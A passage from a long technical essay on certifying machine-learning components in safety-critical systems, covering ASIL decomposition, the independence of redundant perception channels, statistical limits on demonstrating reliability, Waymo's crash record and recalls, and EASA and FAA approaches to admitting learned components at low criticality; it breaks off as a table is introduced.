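Under an ISO 26262 rule called ASIL decomposition, engineers can already divide one strict requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, or one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A. Engineers may also keep one element at ASIL D and apply only ordinary quality management to the other.

Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself. In a pedestrian-braking system, the camera channel and the radar channel must each be able to trigger the brakes in time. This protects against missed pedestrians but not against ghost braking, because either channel can trigger the brakes unnecessarily. If both channels must agree before the system brakes, it is protected against ghost braking but not against missed pedestrians. Two channels that can only output "brake" or "don't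 brake" therefore cannot receive the credit for both of SMIRK's hazards at once.

The standard also requires sufficient independence between the elements. Engineers have to look for common causes of failure and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one element disables the other, so they check power supplies, clocks, processors, shared software and wiring. Two copies of the same program do not normally count as independent. The targets for random hardware failure stay at the original ASIL, so decomposition mainly reduces the rigour of development, and it does not provide a failure rate for the result.

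For learned channels, the list of shared causes must also include training images, labelling instructions, simulators and any pre-trained weights that both networks started from. Even a thorough search for shared causes leaves the problem that Eckhardt and Lee identified, which is that some inputs are harder than others, even for independently written programs. Knight and Leveson's students shared no code, and their programs would have looked independent to an analyst searching for common parts, but some still failed on the same inputs.

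Aviation has a comparable rule. Fenn and colleagues note that a main channel at DAL A may have a backup at DAL C if the two are sufficiently independent, and they suggest reversing the levels when the main channel is learned, so that the backup is at DAL A. EASA does not yet accept learned components at DAL A, so the reversed rule pairs a network with conventional equipment and gives no credit for pairing two networks.

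### Mobileye's argument and the reply

Mobileye's driverless design, which it calls True Redundancy, is built around two perception subsystems. One builds a world model from cameras alone, and the other from radar and lidar. Each is meant to be able to drive the car without the other. Mobileye argues that it can therefore validate each subsystem to a moderate failure rate, which takes far less driving than validating the whole system directly to the combined target.

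The design has advantages over voting among networks that share a camera. The two subsystems measure different physical quantities, and the developers can test each one separately, so good radar performance cannot mask a weakness in the cameras. The subsystems also do not have to be perfectly independent. If two channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands failed together ten times as often as independence predicts, the pair would still fail only once in 10 million demands.

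However, someone would have to show that the factor is ten and not a thousand. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that no feasible test can validate independence. Showing directly that two channels fail together no more than once in 100 million demands would require the same test campaign that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

A smaller test provides little evidence about independence. The pair that fails together once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times the rate expected if failures were independent, would have about a 74% chance of showing no joint failures in 30,000 demands. The developers could easily mistake that clean record for evidence of independence.

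Bloomfield and Rushby also see no strong reason to expect diverse systems to fail independently. Some situations are hard for any perception system, and these do not seem to become rarer as developers work through them. They accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they reject multiplying the systems' failure probabilities together. They would instead use diverse perception to reduce how often a conventional backup guard has to act.

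On present evidence, their argument is the stronger one. Physical differences between sensors are a good reason to expect fewer joint failures, but they do not establish how many fewer, and that determines whether the pair fails once in 10 million demands or once in 100,000.

### Measurements that would justify a number

A developer who wants numerical credit for using two channels should count their joint failures directly, which avoids having to assume that they fail independently. Both channels would have to process the same real encounters, with the correct answers coming from a source that neither channel uses. Failures should be counted per encounter, because a pedestrian missed in one image may be found in time in the next. Three million encounters without a joint failure would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the joint failure rate is at most one in a million encounters under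 conditions like those of the test.

Developers can reduce the number of test encounters they need by testing hard conditions separately. If rain at dusk accounts for 0.1% of encounters, 3,000 such encounters without a joint failure limit joint failures in rain at dusk to one in a million of all encounters. Developers need a reliable figure for how common rain at dusk is, and they must repeat the process for glare, partly hidden pedestrians, unusual clothing and every other condition they can name. The estimate leaves out conditions that nobody has named, so developers still need to sample some ordinary driving at random.

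For a safety function, the figure to report is the joint failure rate, with its upper confidence limit. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes redundancy effectiveness, the fraction of the gain expected under independence that voting delivers. This measure suits comparisons between programs that fail fairly often. For the pair that fails together once in 100,000 demands, it would be about 90%, because the second channel removes nine-tenths of the failures. A reader could mistake that for near-independence, although the pair fails together a thousand times as often as independent channels would.

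Developers should count false alarms in the same trial, with the finished car's voting rule and timing, since a rule that detects every pedestrian may also brake too often when no one is there. They also need to keep the recorded encounters and rerun them after every retraining, because updating either network creates a new pair whose joint failure rate nobody has measured. The encounters in which only one channel detected the pedestrian need particular attention.

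## The case for judging the whole system by its operating record

Companies that already run a fleet can count how many people their vehicles hurt, which is a more direct measure than the joint failures of two channels. On this view, a deployed system should be judged by whether it harms fewer people than whatever it replaces. A driverless taxi, for example, would be compared with the human drivers who would otherwise have covered the same miles.

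Judging the whole system by its operating record doesn't require anyone to interpret a network's weights or show that two channels fail independently. The record also reflects hazards that no engineer thought of and other drivers' reactions to the vehicle. Supporters add that delaying release leads to more deaths. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, cites a RAND Corporation study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

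The difficulty is that serious harm is rare, so a fleet has to travel a very long way before its record means much.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and one failure does not make another more likely. The probability of no failures in *n* hours is then e^(−λ*n*). The higher the true rate, the more surprising a clean test would be. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set the probability of a clean test to 5%:

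e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

A system that runs for *n* hours without failure therefore has, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about 3/*n* per hour. The 3 becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. The rule also works per mile or per demand, and the figure of 3,000 successes for a SIL 3 braking function came from it.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US road death rate of 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. The table uses 1.2.

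| Claim | Rate to show | Exposure needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner: one catastrophic failure condition | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours |
| Car: no more deaths than with human drivers | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million miles |
| Car: a tenth as many deaths | 0.12 per 100 million miles | 2.5 billion miles |
| Car: a hundredth as many deaths | 0.012 per 100 million miles | 25 billion miles |

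A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years to accumulate three billion hours. Waymo reports that its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could reach the first target for cars, 250 million miles, in about 14 months. Demonstrating a death rate one hundredth of the human rate would take the same fleet 120 years.

The stricter targets matter because the public may not accept driverless cars that are only as safe as human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there kill ten times as many. Bloomfield and Rushby think driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. At an average of 25 miles an hour, a hundredfold improvement means about three deaths per billion hours, which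 is close to aviation's limit.

### Where the argument comes from

Long before driverless cars, Butler and Finelli found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability of life-critical software, with or without redundant versions. They also found that reliability growth models, which predict the future failure rate from the trend as developers find and fix faults, still require excessive testing.

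Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, distinguish achieving a very low failure rate from demonstrating it. A program might well fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody could show this by running it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, yet recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

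RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the calculation to cars. To show that it matches the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require nearly 100 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matches human drivers on that measure.

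### Using prior confidence

The 3/*n* rule uses no information except the test result. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this limitation with the prediction that a system known only to have run for *n* hours without a failure has about a 50–50 chance of running for another *n* hours without one. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, the chance of a further *t* hours without failure is *n*/(*n* + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *n*.

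Engineers usually know more than this. After conventional assurance, they might be 95% confident that a program contains no dangerous fault and so will never fail dangerously. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with the test result. For the remaining 5%, it assumes whichever failure rate makes the prediction worst. That rate is neither very high nor very low, because a very high rate would probably have shown up in the test and a very low one would seldom cause a failure afterwards.

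If *p* is the prior confidence that the program has no dangerous fault, the chance of a further *t* hours without failure is at least the smallest value, over all rates λ, of

[*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−λ(*n* + *t*))] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−λ*n*)]

| Prior confidence of no dangerous fault | Chance of no failure in the next *n* hours | Chance of no failure in the next 10*n* hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known, all rates equally plausible | 50% | 9% |
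| 50% | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 95% | at least 98.7% | at least 96.4% |

This is why Bloomfield and Rushby say that a well-assured system that has run for *n* hours without failure will probably run for another 10*n*. However, most of the confidence in the last row predates the test. Engineers who are 95% sure that a program has no dangerous fault already give it at least a 95% chance of never failing, and the test raises this only slightly.

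Staged deployment further reduces the initial testing required. An aircraft type needs assurance for about a billion hours over its lifetime, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that confidence for 100,000 hours might be enough at that point, and 10,000 hours of testing could provide it. If the first year passes without a dangerous failure, those 100,000 hours support confidence for the next million, and so on, reaching a billion in five tenfold steps from the original 10,000.

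### Why a learned component may not qualify

The method relies on a good chance, *p*, that there are no dangerous faults. For a perception network, testing has usually already found such faults, as it did for SMIRK's detector. If *p* is zero, the formula gives no guarantee, however long the test. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore warn that systems with learned components may not qualify for the method.

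A manufacturer could make the claim about the whole car instead, arguing that other parts catch the network's errors before they cause a fatal crash. It would then need a separate reason to trust those parts, for example that one of them is an assured guard. It could also start from prior confidence that the failure rate is very low rather than zero. But for a network, the evidence for a low rate is mostly testing, and the manufacturer can't count the same tests both as grounds for its prior confidence and as new evidence.

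### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo provides by far the best evidence for this approach. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that federal rules require it to file. It compares them with police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

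| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals are calculated from crash counts inferred from Waymo's percentages, and they treat the human rates as exact. The last row is based on only three crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had.

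The benefit varies greatly with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected of human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This adjustment helps Waymo, but without it the human rate would still be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%.

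### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They disregarded the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. A judgement stood if at least two of the three researchers agreed, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They judged that only 22% of the incidents would have, or might have, been reported to the police.

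Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). These results are still in a preprint and depend on subjective readings of reports that companies had often partly redacted. But the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo and made no assumption about how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

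For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Part of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes, and part from the extra weight Waymo gives to the busy districts where its cars drive. The estimated reduction in the city is 90% with Waymo's benchmark figures and 76% with those of Teoh and colleagues. Both studies find a benefit, but its size depends considerably on the comparison group.

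Estimates remain uncertain for categories with few crashes. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, which is a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the interval around that estimate runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, since nobody on board can be hurt. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Of those 31, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people on board. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by a similar proportion.

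### Objections to the comparison group

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the figures mainly reflect the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance. Waymo did the analysis with the insurer Swiss Re, so it is not independent.

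It is harder to decide how the benchmark should treat distracted and drunk drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that their benchmark describes how people actually drive, not how well they could, and that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Comparing the fleet with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The actual average is a reasonable starting point for deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, because it approximates the driving they replace.

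Nobody can repeat these comparisons for the rest of the industry, because other companies publish little or no mileage and US law does not require them to. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company that files federal crash reports, but can compare only the mix of crash types. Halving the number of crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged, so this method cannot show whether a company's cars are safe.

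### Recalls and investigations

Meanwhile, federal investigators were finding faults that had not shown up in the injury rates. In 2025 the Austin school district reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, including one while a student was still crossing, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The cause, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, was that Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

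Waymo's December 2025 recall of more than 3,000 vehicles was a software update it had already installed. Its safety chief said the update made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, later opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the school bus violations came after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

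More recalls followed in 2026:

- *Flooded roads.* Cars slowed for standing water on faster roads but did not always stop. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).
- *Closed freeways.* Cars drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times, and Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) puts the number recalled at 3,871. California later barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving throughout the country.
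- *Traffic officers.* Waymo updated its software after a collision in which a car was following an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports this recall.

NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before impact.

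These cases are consistent with the low injury rates, but they show that such rates can miss dangerous faults. Waymo said that no collision had resulted from the school-bus or freeway faults, and its safety comparison excludes freeways. A dangerous behavior can also persist for a long time before it hurts anyone. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, there would be a 98% chance that 19 passes hit nobody. Observers counted the violations, so they found the fault without waiting for an injury.

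### What an update does to the record

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the system stays the same throughout the *n* hours, so strictly, every software change resets *n* to zero. Most changes are small, and discarding all the evidence from the previous version would be wasteful, but the earlier hours count only if someone can show that the new version is at least as safe. Retraining can add new errors even as overall accuracy rises, as it did with the attack detector.

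Waymo's comparison pools all its software releases, because smaller groups of miles give less precise results. Pooling is suitable for measuring how the service as a whole has affected road safety, but it gives much weaker evidence about the version on the road today. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million, and an update then doubles that rate. After another 20 million miles, the pooled rate would be only 0.73, and the reduction relative to human drivers would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

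A company can also examine each software version separately, but only for common outcomes. The school-bus recall covered releases from 20 August 2025 until just before the 5 November release. In those 11 weeks, at its current mileage, Waymo's fleet would drive about 44 million miles and have about 29 injury crashes. A doubling of injury crashes would be obvious, but an increase of a fifth would mean six more, which could easily be chance. Human drivers would have about one fatal crash over the same distance, so a fault that causes fatal crashes might well go unnoticed until the next update.

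For this reason, Waymo uses a safety case rather than the operating record to approve each new software release, and then checks that judgement against road data. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case. Judging the system by its record therefore still depends on some other form of assurance for every new release.

### Deaths, new cities and other machines

The operating record strongly supports the claim that Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the surface streets it serves. The company's own figures, the IIHS study and the insurance claims all show a lower rate, and the known weaknesses in the data can't explain differences this large.

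The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo has passed 250 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes. The company groups deaths with serious injuries and says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes up to the end of 2024. Human drivers on comparable streets had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over 50 million miles.

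Even at 271.3 million miles, a few fatal crashes could change the conclusion. If Waymo's cars had been in two, whoever caused them, the upper limit would be 2.3 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations cover only the kinds of crash that people have already had.

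A new city presents the same problem on a smaller scale. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same 8.6 million miles. With no crashes over that distance, the true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record is already good evidence of fewer injury crashes overall, with about seven where human drivers would have had 56. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in it.

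The evidence applies even less to other machines. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 11 million hours. Even if none of those hours had included a dangerous failure, they would support a failure rate of at most about 3 in 10 million hours, which falls within SIL 2. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is almost 300 times stricter. The manufacturer of a new factory robot or landing system has no operating hours when it first asks for approval.

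## The case for admitting machine learning to low-criticality functions first

A manufacturer with no operating hours can start collecting them in functions where a failure does little harm. European and American aviation authorities both favor gaining experience with learned components in undemanding roles first, then admitting them to more dangerous ones as the methods for assuring them are shown to work.

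Aviation authorities already have a scale of criticality in their assurance levels (DALs). A minor failure (DAL D) slightly increases the crew's workload. A major one (DAL C) significantly reduces safety margins and may cause injuries. Hazardous and catastrophic failures (DAL B and A) can kill people. EASA will at first accept learned components only at DAL C and below. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. EASA also does not lower the level merely because the network is one part of a larger system.

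### EASA's proposed rules

EASA separately grades AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 software assists a person, Level 2 software may decide or act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 software operates with little or no human intervention in real time. Software that shows a pilot in fog whether the runway is clear is at Level 1, yet one error could destroy the aircraft. A small drone that inspects power lines by itself is at Level 3, even if it flies over empty fields where a crash might hurt nobody.

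EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. The proposal includes both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data.

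In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it deliberately limits how critical an AI system may be at first and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Manufacturers may retrain a model offline and release the new version through a documented change process. They must also define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations in service. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* quotes the agency's aim of "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

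The rules will not be final for some time. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to the regulations for each field of aviation, was due in 2026 but had not yet been published. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (software that reasons with explicit rules) and Level 3 systems. The announcement mentions no change to the limit on criticality.

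The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' organisation, wants tighter rules. It told Halldale that AI should have no operational authority, even limited, in safety-critical contexts. It also considers "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, unsuitable for aircraft. Applied strictly, the objection to black boxes would exclude most neural networks, even those that could do little harm.

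### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

Aviation regulators often accept an industry standard as a way of meeting their rules, as EASA and the FAA do with DO-178C for airborne software. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, founded in 2019, is writing a counterpart for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a processor design for neural networks, predicts that regulators will accept the new standard in the same way.

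SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides that the committee presented to the FAA, defines the draft's new term "machine learning constituent" as a bounded set of one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Assessors treat this set as a single entity. In SMIRK, the constituent would include the pedestrian detector and any code that prepares the camera image for it, but not the brake controller. Engineers follow the special process for learning inside this boundary and conventional system development outside it.

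The new standard would leave the existing ones in place and add a layer between them.

| Layer | Standard | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and systems | ED-79B/ARP4754B | Functions, architecture and assurance levels |
| Machine learning constituent | ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Requirements, data, training and verification of the model |
| Software | ED-12C/DO-178C | The code that runs the model |
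| Hardware | ED-80/DO-254 | The electronics that the code runs on |

After mapping the model onto the real architecture, engineers must also check that it still performs as it did in training. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this check has to happen after integration because engineers cannot do it on separate pieces of software or hardware.

The first issue of the standard covers only models that developers train offline by supervised learning and then freeze, in equipment for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and for air traffic management. Engineers still begin with a conventional hazard assessment, and if the result is stricter than DAL C, they cannot use the standard. The committee says it set this limit because the technology is new. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee's members, who include the regulators, have not agreed on even initial guidance for DAL A or B.

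According to the committee's slides, a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting errors. The two statements are compatible only if a "correct" model is one that errs no more often than its requirements allow. An assessor then depends heavily on whoever chose the threshold, as SMIRK's assessors did when the limit on missed pedestrians rose from 1% to 3%.

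The standard has not yet been published. An earlier version of EUROCAE's committee page gave a target of 31 December 2025. In August 2025, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming for June 2026. That month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its annual report, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now shows a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The limits above come from the seventh draft, so the final text may differ. The committee expects to publish worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning in mid-2027.

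The delay also affects EASA's rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main worry about the standard was whether it would be ready in time to support those rules.

### The FAA's route through individual applications

EASA wrote general guidance before approving anything, whereas the FAA, in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), expects general methods to grow out of particular projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the roadmap, applicants should use existing safety processes unless those are clearly inadequate. The FAA will begin with frozen models in less critical functions, such as advisory functions at DAL D. It also wants to use the differences in risk between kinds of flying, since a network failure on an experimental aircraft, a drone or a cargo flight endangers fewer people.

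The FAA has a different objection to the draft standard, which it thinks emphasises the development process too much and the finished model too little. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them:

- *Precision.* How closely do the outputs match the expected outputs in the data?
- *Behaviour.* What does the model do inside its operating domain, and outside it?
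- *Expected error.* How large an error should users expect when the model makes predictions?
- *Confidence.* How good is the calculation of the output, in statistical terms?
- *Sensitivity.* How far does the output move when an input changes slightly?
- *Completeness.* Do the data cover all valid inputs?

This disagreement affects how anyone could raise the limit. Experience with one well-run project supports the next if regulators mainly assess the process, but if they assess the finished model, developers have to produce most of the evidence again for each new network.

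### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

The FAA's best-documented case is Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that suggests an aircraft's best cruising altitude. This altitude changes during a flight as the aircraft burns fuel and the wind varies. An existing algorithm could calculate it but needed a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced the algorithm with a compact neural network.

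Collins and the FAA chose the function because it could do little harm. It only makes recommendations, and a pilot decides whether to follow them, so they classified it as DAL D. The company then submitted a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

- the design of the network and its intended use, including the operating domain;
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings;
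- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability, and the criteria for the advisory function.

The two sides agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness regulations. The FAA recorded this in an approved issue paper, its usual document for settling a new certification question on a particular project. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The network had to meet the normal requirements even though it was only one part of the software.

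Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify a learned component, but their account supports a narrower claim. They describe an agreement about what evidence would be enough, and do not say that the FAA has approved a product containing the network. They also publish none of the test results, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the agreement was.

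Outsiders can judge how much DAL D leaves out. DO-178C sets far fewer objectives for software at this level than at any stricter one.

| Level | Objectives in DO-178C | Structural coverage that tests must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| DAL A | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| DAL B | 69 | Every decision |
| DAL C | 62 | Every statement |
| DAL D | 26 | None |

At DAL D, applicants do not have to trace source code to detailed requirements or measure structural coverage, so two of the main obstacles to certifying a network hardly arise. The largest step on this scale is from DAL D to DAL C, and the Collins agreement does not show how an applicant would make it.

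### Approvals since 2025

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but no public confirmation has followed. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists its recent AI work, including guidance, proposed rules and research, but mentions no approved product. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* likewise describes any role beyond decision support as a future step.

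So far, the authorities' plan to learn from experience has produced very little that outsiders can examine, although a manufacturer may have obtained an approval without announcing it.

### Why low criticality is a good place to be wrong

There is still a strong argument for starting with low-criticality functions, because unexpected failures there do little harm. SMIRK's training data included no construction worker, and the training data for a cruise-level adviser could similarly lack flights with an unusually heavy load. The adviser might then suggest an altitude that the aircraft cannot reach efficiently. The pilot would decline the suggestion, or accept it and waste some fuel.

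Such a mistake is useful because it tests the assurance methods as well as the network. Before release, the applicant claims that the data cover the operating domain and that the error rate is below some limit, and experience in service then shows whether those claims were true. If an applicant predicts one bad recommendation in 1,000 and the airlines find five, regulators learn, without any deaths, that the methods were too optimistic. A record of this kind is needed before anyone relies on learning assurance at DAL A.

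Starting small also gives regulators practice. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, one speaker says the FAA wants industry to help teach it through incremental certification. A first project will probably reveal missing definitions and unclear responsibilities, and it is better to find these in a fuel-saving tool than in a landing system.

These benefits depend on someone noticing the errors. A pilot who ignores a poor suggestion may not report it, and a slightly wasteful altitude looks the same as an efficient one. To catch these errors, the airline would have to record each recommendation and compare it later with a better answer.

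### How little an adviser reveals about a landing system

Critics can object that experience with the cruise-level adviser would do little to prepare engineers for more critical functions. The adviser's network replaces a conventional algorithm, which engineers can run on the ground to get the expected answer for any input. Similarly, the networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system, replace a large table. Nobody has such an algorithm or table for recognising a pedestrian or a runway in fog. The problem of specifying a function by examples is therefore much less severe for the adviser than for perception, and a good record with the adviser would be little evidence of how well engineers can manage without a specification.

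Collins's principle, as its speaker says in Autonomy Global, is that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it uses a neural network or ordinary code. That is reasonable when someone can say what the behaviour should be in every case, but it leaves the same gap when no one can.

The adviser is classified at DAL D because a pilot checks its suggestions, but people check less carefully when a tool is nearly always right. If pilots stop checking after hundreds of good suggestions, part of the reason for the low classification no longer holds. EASA acknowledges that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. But the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 leaves human factors out of scope, and EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on them.

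This objection is largely right about advisory tools, but some functions have low criticality because nobody is nearby. If a small cargo drone lands by camera on a fenced site, no pilot checks the network, and a crash would destroy only the drone and its parcels. Regulators would learn far more about perception from 100,000 such landings than from the same number of altitude suggestions. The FAA's idea of starting with drones and cargo flights allows for this. On present evidence, using machine learning for such landings is a better way to prepare for critical functions than using it in advisory tools that pilots can overrule.

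### Safety benefits that the limit excludes

Limiting machine learning to low-criticality functions can also exclude uses that could improve safety. EASA itself says that some uses of AI bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who write for helicopter makers among others, want systems that detect unforeseen obstacles and automatically recalculate a safe path. If such a system steers the aircraft close to the ground, a wrong command can kill everyone on board, so the limit prevents it from using machine learning.

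Suppose helicopters of some type fly into obstacles once in a million flight hours. A learned system prevents 90% of these crashes but causes a crash of its own once in 10 million hours. The total crash rate falls by 80%, to 0.2 per million hours. Anyone who judges systems by whether they harm fewer people than what they replace would accept this one, but the authorities would reject it because it fails 100 times as often as the limit for a catastrophic failure condition allows.

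The authorities can answer that the example assumes a crash rate that nobody has established. A fleet would have to fly about 30 million hours without a crash caused by the system to show that it causes no more than one in 10 million hours. Without that evidence, the authorities can't rule out a rate of one in 100,000 hours, which would make flying ten times more dangerous.

The limit also excludes less than it first appears to. A system that only warns of obstacles leaves the crew to fly the aircraft, and if it misses one, they are often no worse off than without it. A hazard assessment could well place it at DAL C, provided crews keep watching for obstacles themselves and false warnings do not provoke dangerous manoeuvres. Warnings alone might provide much of the benefit. The loss is greatest where the crew has no time to react or there is no crew.

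### Evidence for raising the limit

Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA's constraints will be revisited as assurance techniques improve, but name no test for when the techniques are good enough. Service experience alone could justify only part of the rise. The table applies the 3/*n* rule to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

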